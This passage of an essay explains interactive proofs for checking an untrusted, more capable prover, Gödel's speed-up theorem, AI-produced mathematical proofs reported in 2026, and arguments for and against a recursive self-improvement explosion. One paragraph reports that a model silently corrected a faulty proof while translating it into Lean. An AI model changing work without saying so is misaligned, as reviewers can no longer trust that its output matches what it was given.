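equals 1 if a setting obeys both rules and 0 if it doesn't, so the claim is that its eight values add up to 5. The formula also has values at numbers other than 0 and 1, and the protocol relies on them:

1. The prover adds up g over all settings of y and z, leaves x open, and sends the result, x + 2. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 2 and 3, and confirms that they add up to 5.
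2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100 for x, say 10. Since x + 2 is then 12, the prover must now show that the values of g(10, y, z) add up to 12.
3. The prover sends 10 + y − 9y<sup>2</sup>. This gives 10 at y = 0 and 2 at y = 1, which add up to 12. The verifier picks y = 3, where the expression equals −68.
4. The prover sends 34z − 51. This gives −51 and −17, which add up to −68. The verifier picks z = 7, where the expression equals 187.
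5. The verifier works out g(10, 3, 7) without help. It is (−17) × (−11) = 187, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose the prover claims six settings instead. It can't send x + 2, which gives a total of 5, so it might send 2x + 2, which gives 6. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and these two cross at x = 0. Unless the verifier picks 0, the prover has another false claim to defend. At x = 10, for example, it must show that the remaining values add up to 22 when they add up to 12. The verifier's calculation at the end exposes any false claim that is left. The expressions for y contain a square and can agree at two points, so the verifier accepts a false claim with a probability of at most 4 in 101. Choosing from a billion numbers lowers that to about 4 in a billion.

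With 60 switches, the prover has to add up about 10<sup>18</sup> values, while the verifier reads 60 short messages and evaluates the formula once.

The prover must not be able to predict the verifier's numbers, or it could prepare lies that agree with the truth at exactly those points. A closed community has no outside randomness, so it would have to generate the numbers from a secret that the prover can't work out. That may be hard if the prover is much more intelligent than the verifier and knows how the community works.

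### One prover, two provers and entangled provers

Adi Shamir extended the sum-check method in 1990 and proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding who can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A complete winning strategy may be far too long to write down, yet a strong player could convince a weak one that it exists. One prover can't go beyond PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can calculate the best possible prover's chance of success.

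Generalized chess probably lies outside PSPACE, but a verifier can check claims about it by questioning two provers separately. Michael Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson proposed this arrangement in 1988. The provers may agree on a plan beforehand but can't communicate once the questions start.

Separating two provers helps a verifier catch a false claim. Suppose they claim that some setting of a group of switches obeys all of 1,000 rules, each involving three switches. The verifier picks a rule at random and asks the first prover how its three switches are set. It asks the second prover about just one of those switches, without naming the rule. A single prover answering both questions could always pass by inventing positions that satisfy the chosen rule and repeating one of them. But the second prover doesn't know which rule the verifier chose, so its planned answers amount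 to one fixed setting of all the switches. If no setting obeys every rule, that setting breaks at least one. When the verifier picks a broken rule, the first prover must either give positions that break it or differ from the second prover's planned answer on at least one switch. The verifier catches them with probability at least 1 in 3,000 each round, so their chance of passing 30,000 rounds is at most about 1 in 22,000.

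Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1990 that MIP = NEXP. MIP is the class of problems that a verifier can check by using several separated provers, and NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have written proofs of up to exponential length. The verifier can therefore confirm that an enormous proof is correct while reading only a tiny part of it. A community could use two copies of one strong mind as the provers. The copies would think alike, but the method works even if the provers agree on a plan in advance. The community only has to be sure that the copies can't send each other messages.

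In *MIP\* = RE* (2020), Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen considered provers that share entangled particles. The results of measuring such particles can match more closely than any advance plan allows, although they can't carry a message. This gives dishonest provers new ways to coordinate, but it also lets the verifier set harder tests. Provers can pass some of these only by measuring many entangled particles in a prescribed way. The results can serve as random questions that would take the verifier too long to write out. The provers in effect question themselves, which reduces the verifier's work, and Ji and colleagues showed how to repeat this reduction without limit.

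RE contains every problem whose "yes" answers a program can eventually confirm, and the halting problem is among the hardest of them. Two entangled provers can therefore convince a polynomial-time verifier that a program halts, even if the program takes too long for the verifier to run.

This doesn't let anyone solve the halting problem. The provers still have to discover that the program halts, and in general they can do no better than run it. If it never halts, no provers can convince the verifier, but they might also fail because they haven't run it for long enough. The amount of entanglement they need also grows faster than any computable function of the program's length. If it didn't, an algorithm could compute the provers' best chance of success and so decide whether the program halts.

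### Theorems with no short proof

All these results assume a prover that can do the required computation, so a community can accept only what some mind within its reach can find. For a typical puzzle with 400 switches, every known way to play the prover's part in a sum-check takes something like 2<sup>400</sup> steps, about as many as the whole observable universe could have performed.

A claim can also be provable in a theory but have no proof short enough to write down. Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 that a stronger theory can shorten such proofs enormously. A general version of his speed-up theorem concerns a consistent theory T with enough arithmetic and a statement S that T can't prove. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of T has a proof of some length n once S is an axiom, but no proof in T alone shorter than f(n). The argument is short:

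1. With S as an axiom, "S or X" has a proof of a few lines for any statement X.
2. Suppose that whenever T alone can prove "S or X", it can do so within f(n) symbols, where n is the length of those few lines.
3. A program could then decide whether T proves "S or X" by checking every proof up to that length.
4. T proves "S or X" exactly when T plus "S is false" proves X. The program would therefore decide what this second theory proves, which is impossible for any consistent theory with enough arithmetic.

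If T is consistent, the statement "T has no proof of this statement with fewer than 10<sup>100</sup> symbols" is true. If T had such a proof, the statement would be false, and T could also prove it false by a check of that proof, which would make T inconsistent. T can prove the statement by checking that no string of fewer than 10<sup>100</sup> symbols is a proof of it, but this takes at least 10<sup>100</sup> symbols, more than the observable universe can store by Lloyd's estimate. Adding the axiom that T is consistent turns the argument for the statement's truth into a proof of a few pages.

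Myhill's machines give their children this axiom, so a child can also prove some of its parent's theorems far more quickly than the parent can. The parent can check every step of the child's proof, but it has no reason to accept the conclusion unless it accepts the new axiom.

### The mathematics of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. About 42 per cent of the main results had machine-checked proofs in Lean. Such proofs give the same protection against an untrustworthy author without any questioning.

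OpenAI acknowledged that the other results were at various stages of verification and that some might contain errors, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A day after publication, it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because of a single sign error, which ruined the main argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI attributed the discovery of the error to an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

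More errors probably remain. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some will have errors that may be serious, and he worries most about those without Lean proofs. An error in one manuscript can also spread to others that rely on it. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a manuscript which argues that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That argument depended on two other new manuscripts that nobody had yet confirmed.

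The quasi-Riemann hypothesis has had the closest scrutiny. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the interesting zeros of the zeta function have a real part of ½. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof of the weaker result that none has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard Lean library's definition of the function, and that someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check. Number theorists have also worked through the reasoning, and one told Quanta Magazine (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026) that it was a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech believed that a second manuscript, with the weaker bound 11/12, was correct, though kwnorton adds in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* that Dunn and others were still reviewing it.

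Outside work on the rest of the Lean proofs has covered more proofs in less depth. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and found that 40 per cent of the proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13 per cent in the standard library. This is a criticism of the proofs' style and doesn't affect their validity.

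A Lean check establishes only the formal statement, and somebody still has to confirm that this statement means what the manuscript claims. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the collection. The written argument also needs its own check. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x<sup>3</sup> − x<sup>2</sup> − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)<sup>2</sup>, but the correct factorization is (x − 1)<sup>2</sup>(x + 1). The model silently corrected the mistake when asked to translate the proof into Lean, and Lean accepted the corrected proof.

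Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean version requires five. They conclude that the Lean proof supports the theorem, but that the written argument still needs ordinary review. They don't claim that the paper is wrong.

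Formal proofs also take work to produce. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said its model found the Navier-Stokes solution in about 88 hours and that formalizing and verifying it took another 17. Epoch AI describes an 18-page paper that could cite a deep earlier result, but the Lean version had to derive that result from first principles because the library didn't contain it.

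The most extreme case came from Anthropic. On 20 November 2026, its mathematician Levent Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code, produced with Claude, that he said proved the full Riemann hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, a day later, two Lean organizations certified both the statement and the proof after running several independent checkers. Alpöge said that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument.

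By 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking that version the next day. He has also begun to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes his account as 265 pages long and still incomplete.

So mathematicians had strong reasons to accept the theorem before any of them could explain why it was true. But the case doesn't show that the proof was beyond human ability. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had already shared a 900-page draft proof written without AI, which other mathematicians were still working through.

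## What the ceilings imply for recursive self-improvement

The companies whose models produced these proofs also use them to develop new models. If each generation of AI is better at this work than the last, progress could keep speeding up. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that it would. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that people would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

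### The argument premise by premise

Good's conclusion requires the machine to design something better than itself, and being a better designer than people does not obviously guarantee that. Chalmers supplied the missing step in 2010. Suppose people build a machine, M, that is better than they are at designing machines. M can then design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. People designed M, so M can design a machine more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

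This step assumes that a better designer can always produce a better product. That assumption fails where people can already build the best possible product. Many programmers can write a program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, and no designer, however intelligent, can write one that plays better.

The full argument has three premises. Each allows for exceptions that Chalmers calls defeaters, such as a disaster, a ban or a loss of interest:

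1. **There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, within centuries.** The brain is a physical mechanism, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate one. Evolution also produced human intelligence without any foresight, and people who can plan should manage it faster.
2. **If so, AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades.** Once a program or a training method works, engineers can usually improve it. This isn't true of every method. Biological reproduction creates human-level minds, but parents can't produce geniuses by getting better at it, and beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer.
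3. **If so, AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse will follow within decades.** Each system builds a better one, and enough steps add up to an enormous difference.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations bring a hundredfold increase, so the thesis only has to hold for about that many steps. But the gains might halve each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on. Improvement would then never stop, yet no generation would ever be more than about 21 per cent above the starting level.

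Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because small differences in ability can greatly affect what a person designs. Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. This is evidence that ability matters for design, but not that gains in ability lead to further gains, since Turing's computers were not better than he was at designing computers.

A series could also get stuck at a design that no small change improves. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely near the human level, because designs can vary in so many ways that some path upwards probably remains open. An intelligent designer can also move directly to a promising design that differs substantially from the current one, which evolution cannot do.

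The argument doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. If better programmers can write proportionately better programmers, programming ability would explode, and so would any ability that rises with it. How many abilities rise with it is, for Chalmers, an open question. For example, a series of ever better programmers might make little progress at resolving wars.

### Endless, far-reaching or fast

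The term "intelligence explosion" can mean that improvement never ends, that it goes far past the human level, or that it happens quickly. These claims are independent. The series with shrinking gains continues forever without going far past the human level, and a lineage that doubled its abilities every million years would eventually go far past it, but slowly.

Physics rules out endless improvement in a bounded region. Such a region can hold only a finite amount of information, so only finitely many different machines can exist there. If each machine is better than the one before on a single fixed scale, no machine appears twice and the series must stop. But the number of possible machines is so large that the community might never notice this limit.

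With unlimited memory, there could be an endless series of programs with rising Legg-Hutter scores, because for every program there is another that outscores it. No score can exceed 1, so the gains would have to shrink towards zero. The results of Alexander and Löb rule out endless series only if each agent knows that its successor is truthful or that its successor's proofs are correct.

A ceiling on intelligence would stop self-improving machines from going far past the human level only if humans are already near it. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, cites estimates that a human brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, while Bremermann's limit for a kilogram of matter is about 10<sup>50</sup> bits a second. The units differ, but a gap of more than 30 powers of ten leaves plenty of room for faster machines. The extra speed might not make them more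 intelligent, however. Hutter doubts that humans are close to the best possible at achieving goals but says he cannot rule it out. Chalmers says it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached an upper limit.

The ceiling on computability doesn't help refute this claim either, because a person with unlimited time and paper already reaches it. The information ceiling does apply to a closed community, which could never know more than people do about facts that its starting program leaves open, but AI systems that run experiments are not closed.

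The theorems about computability, proof and ordinals do not involve time, so they set no limit on how quickly improvements arrive. That speed depends on how much computation the improvements require, what share of the work has to happen in sequence, how long signals take to travel, and how much outside information is needed. An experiment on a new material takes just as long if the experimenter thinks a million times faster, and so does a test of whether a new agent still works well after a year.

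### When growth feeds on itself

A simple model shows how much the speed of improvement depends on feedback:

dI/dt = c · I<sup>k</sup>

Here I is intelligence as a multiple of its starting level, dI/dt is the rate at which it rises, and c is the growth rate at the start. The number k measures how strongly present intelligence adds to further gains. With c = 0.1, intelligence initially grows at 10 per cent a year whatever k is, but the curves for different values of k soon separate.

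| Years | k = ½ | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | No value |
| 50 | 12 | 148 | No value |

With k = ½, the first three doublings take about 8, 12 and 17 years. With k = 1, every doubling takes about seven years, which is exponential growth. With k = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so intelligence becomes infinite in year 10 and the model has no values after that. Any k above 1 makes intelligence infinite in a finite time, though with k = 1.1 this takes 100 years.

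The curve for k = ½ also eventually passes any level. Disputes about k in this model are therefore about how fast the curve rises, and the model has no ceiling unless someone adds one.

Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction underlies AIXI, described growth with k = 2 in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are programs that run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years in total. Hutter considers this the most compelling argument for a singularity, which he defines as an infinite change in finite time, but he expects physics to prevent one in this strict sense.

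The schedule breaks down by the 62nd doubling, which would have to take less time than light needs to cross a one-centimetre chip. The researchers could not send a message across the chip in that time. Chalmers notes that finite energy would stop the process even in a universe without relativity or quantum mechanics.

Manufacturing would probably interfere much sooner. If a factory needs three months to make each generation of chips, however fast the designers think, speed can double at most four times a year. Speed could still grow about a trillionfold in ten years, but this growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. So progress could be very fast even if a true singularity is impossible. Hutter similarly argues that today's computers are so far below the physical limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would change the world almost beyond recognition.

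Genewein and colleagues point out that growth in finite natural systems usually slows long before it could become infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. Multiplying the right side of the model by (1 − I/L) gives such a curve, in which growth stops when I reaches the ceiling, L.

### More speed and more intelligence

Solomonoff's argument is about the speed of computers. Hutter asks what extra speed would do for a society of intelligent programs in a simulated world, and finds that the answer depends on how they use it:

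- If the programs and their surroundings speed up equally, the inhabitants notice nothing, except that the world outside appears to slow down.
- If only the programs speed up, they can think for longer about each observation. Their decisions should improve, perhaps only up to a point, because they have no more information than before.
- If the extra computing power goes into more inhabitants, no individual becomes more intelligent. The society may discover things faster, and as a whole it might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But it is not obvious that this continues as the society grows.

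Hutter finds an intelligence explosion implausible with a fixed amount of computing power, even if the programs improve their own algorithms. He doesn't prove this, and for some tasks better algorithms can replace a vast amount of hardware. His reason for separating speed from intelligence is easier to defend. If two programs always give the same answers and one is faster, it is at least unclear that the faster one is more intelligent.

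AIXI, the most intelligent agent, sets a ceiling on intelligence, but whether that ceiling rules out an explosion depends on how intelligence is measured. Hutter illustrates this with chess. Suppose perfect play scores 1 and the best program's score, I, rises steadily to 1 over a year. Nothing explodes on this scale. Now suppose the same programs play the same games but are scored by 1/(1 − I). A score of 0.9 becomes 10, a score of 0.999 becomes 1,000, and the new score goes to infinity by the end of the year.

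Hutter thinks the original scale is more natural for chess, but adds that small differences near the top could still matter enormously in a competition. A ceiling on a score therefore doesn't limit the consequences of getting closer to it.

### Diminishing returns

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh doubts that AI would enter runaway growth, though he doesn't deny that it could surpass humans. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), one of his arguments is that growth may look exponential on one scale and ordinary on another. In chess, for example, every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds.

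Chalmers concedes that the argument for an intelligence explosion fails on some scales for measuring intelligence. He restricts the argument to scales that fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence, but those judgements are vague for minds far above our own. Questions about particular achievements are clearer, such as how long a system takes to prove a theorem or design a chip.

Walsh also argues that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. *AGI Safety Literature Review* answers that AI might gain more powerful ways of representing the world as well as more speed. The dog example is a good objection to the view that faster hardware alone will produce a new kind of mind. It doesn't apply to a process that also changes the program, because the dog in the example thinks faster with the same brain.

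A third argument is that the human level need not be a special threshold. One reason to think it matters is that people now do the research, so a system as good as the researchers can do their work, and an operator can run many copies of it. But Chalmers accepts that recursive self-improvement could in principle start lower, with a simpler system that happened to be good at improving itself.

In his 2015 survey, Yampolskiy collected several other obstacles. One is that self-improvement may quickly reach a fixed point. A program that speeds up other programs might make itself 20 per cent faster on its first pass over its own code, 3 per cent faster on the second, and soon no faster at all. Another is that a mind may be too complicated to understand itself, as a squirrel cannot understand its own brain. Greater intelligence could worsen the problem by making the mind more complicated. Undetected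 errors may also build up over many generations, as harmful mutations can in living things.

These obstacles apply to some methods more than others. The program that speeds up other programs runs out of improvements because it only applies the techniques it already has, while a researcher can find new ones. Self-understanding matters to a builder who works from a design, but not to evolution or to a community that tests many variants. Yampolskiy concludes that we are probably very far from any upper limits, so a process that eventually stopped could still produce what we would call superintelligence. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) matched each of Walsh's six arguments with one from his own survey. He largely agreed with Walsh about the obstacles but disagreed about how much they would matter, and he leaned towards expecting a singularity.

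Sebastian Benthall argued in 2017 that an agent can improve its predictions only so far by rewriting itself. He modelled the agent as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with some assumptions and updates them as data arrive. If such an agent has seen a coin land heads 150 times and tails 75 times, and knows nothing else about the coin, it should put the chance of heads on the next toss at about two thirds. Better code could help it reach that answer sooner, but it needs more tosses to improve the answer. Benthall concluded that fears of an agent making itself superintelligent were misplaced and that policy should focus on data access and storage.

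The argument is correct for an agent that already makes the best use of its data. In most hard problems, unlike in the coin example, nobody can yet work out everything the available data imply, so better code can make a very large difference, as it does in chess. If the agent lacks a measurement, it can take one.

The disagreement is about the size of the returns on cognitive reinvestment, which Yudkowsky identifies as the key issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. These returns are the further improvement a system gets when it applies its improved abilities to its own design. The growth model represents their size by k.

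Bostrom's calculation in *Superintelligence* implies an exponent of 2. He divides the effort spent on improving a system by its recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, to get the rate at which its intelligence, I, rises. If intelligence has doubled every 18 months under constant effort, each unit of effort has produced ever larger gains, so recalcitrance has fallen in inverse proportion to I. If the system later takes over the work, effort rises in proportion to I while recalcitrance keeps falling, so the rate becomes proportional to I<sup>2</sup>.

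In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion rely on growth assumptions like this one without adequately supporting them. According to *Summary*, an online digest of his paper, he replies to Bostrom that hardware improved rapidly over the last fifty years but brought diminishing gains in intelligence. If so, recalcitrance has been rising. The effort has grown too, since keeping up Moore's law has taken far more researchers over time.

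This is a strong objection to Bostrom's calculation, but it doesn't show that k is below 1. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of intelligence and effort rises in proportion to intelligence, k is ½. But a better AI may be cheaper to run, so its operators can afford more copies, and effort may rise faster than intelligence. Genewein and colleagues report faster progress on many benchmarks in recent years. This doesn't refute Thorstad, because the money and computing power behind that progress also grew very quickly.

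### Is civilization the real intelligence?

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, raised a different objection in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he argues that no intelligence is general and that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. In his view, human intelligence is mostly stored in civilization, and the environment limits it more than the brain does, so a better brain by itself would achieve little. Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expects intelligence to keep growing as civilization and AI advance, but only linearly, as he thinks science does, which corresponds to k = 0 in the growth model.

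Chollet cites the "no free lunch" theorem to support his claim that no intelligence is general. The theorem implies that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered him in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), using the example of a rule for predicting coin tosses. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) on the next toss. After 1,000 heads in a row, that probability is about 99.9%.

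If every possible sequence of tosses were equally likely, 1,000 heads would be no reason to expect another, and the rule would do no better on average than guessing. But real coins and most other things behave in regular ways, so some methods work on far more real problems than others. Yudkowsky points out that people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, although neither species evolved there. The theorem therefore rules out only a method that beats guessing on average across all possible problems, and nobody needs such a method.

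The claim about civilization is more serious. Chollet notes that children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that human children have always grown up among people, so evolution never had to produce a brain that could manage without them. The evidence from isolated children therefore doesn't show that such a brain is impossible.

He also compares civilization with the game of Go. Human players built up their knowledge over centuries, learning from games and teachers. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of them after three days of playing against itself, without studying human games. Yudkowsky adds that human civilization taught itself too, since people "didn't learn from aliens" (MIRI).

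The comparison is convincing on one point, that a store of knowledge need not come from a teacher. But the rules of Go determine everything there is to know about the game. People learned much of what they know from harvests, voyages and experiments, which take time and which a computer can't simulate unless someone already knows the rules that govern them. AlphaGo Zero's three days are therefore poor evidence of how quickly AI could rebuild or extend the rest of human knowledge.

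Chollet's view also matters less for a community. A civilization with AI researchers, instruments and laboratories is more than an isolated brain, and it can still improve the members and tools it uses to improve itself. His objection then rests on the claim that such improvement is linear, which depends on how one measures scientific progress. People have also done nearly all the thinking behind that progress so far.

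### The evidence from 2026

AI now does a large share of the routine work of building AI. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's merged code, while people still chose the research directions. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, as rated by the company's own models. Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in on more than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours.

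These figures measure shares of work, and a large share doesn't necessarily bring a large gain in speed. If writing code takes up 20 per cent of the time in a research project, then by Amdahl's formula an AI that wrote all the code instantly would make the project only 1.25 times as fast. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI, which is compatible with the rapid rise in its other figures.

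*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes AI development as a network of loops, in which better AI leads to better research, which leads to better AI. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Whether a loop accelerates progress depends on the product of its elasticities.

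Suppose that AI that is 1 per cent better raises research output by 0.5 per cent, and that 1 per cent more research output makes AI 0.8 per cent better. The product of these two effects is 0.4, so an initial gain of 1 per cent leads to a further 0.4 per cent, then 0.16 per cent and so on, and the total levels off at about 1.7 per cent. If the product were above 1, each gain would be larger than the last.

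Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be getting stronger. They also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones, because AI might get better at the benchmarks used in AI research without getting better at other valuable work. This is an economic version of Chalmers's question about which abilities improve together.

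Another model, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), describes improvement in the whole research system, including the people and procedures that train, test and release new AI systems. Stronger AI increases research productivity, but some of the benefit may be lost at later stages, and each advance may make the next one harder. A better AI system also takes time to start contributing to research. A laboratory with an excellent AI programmer could therefore see little acceleration if testing a new system still takes months.

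Most published research is some way from a closed loop. In nearly all the papers Chen and colleagues surveyed, people or a fixed program supply the standard that a system improves against, and people check the results. Very few systems also rewrite the standard without human review. The survey may miss the most advanced work, since outsiders see only what laboratories choose to publish.

Genewein and colleagues write that the automation of AI research has only just begun and that nobody knows when frictions will slow it down. A shortage of money, one of the practical bottlenecks they list, could have a large effect by itself. They estimate that each year better hardware multiplies effective compute by about 1.5, higher spending by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3, for a combined factor of roughly 11. If spending stopped rising, the combined factor would fall to 4.5. Progress could then slow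 sharply for reasons unrelated to any limit on intelligence.

Rapid growth is no better a test of such a limit. In the S-shaped version of the growth model, with k = 2 and a ceiling 1,000 times the starting level, the ceiling has slowed growth by only 0.2 per cent when intelligence has doubled. Published estimates of the yearly gain from better algorithms range from threefold to sixfold, so no laboratory could detect a difference that small. Researchers could not work out the ceiling's height from the first half of the climb either, unless they already knew k and could measure intelligence on the right scale.
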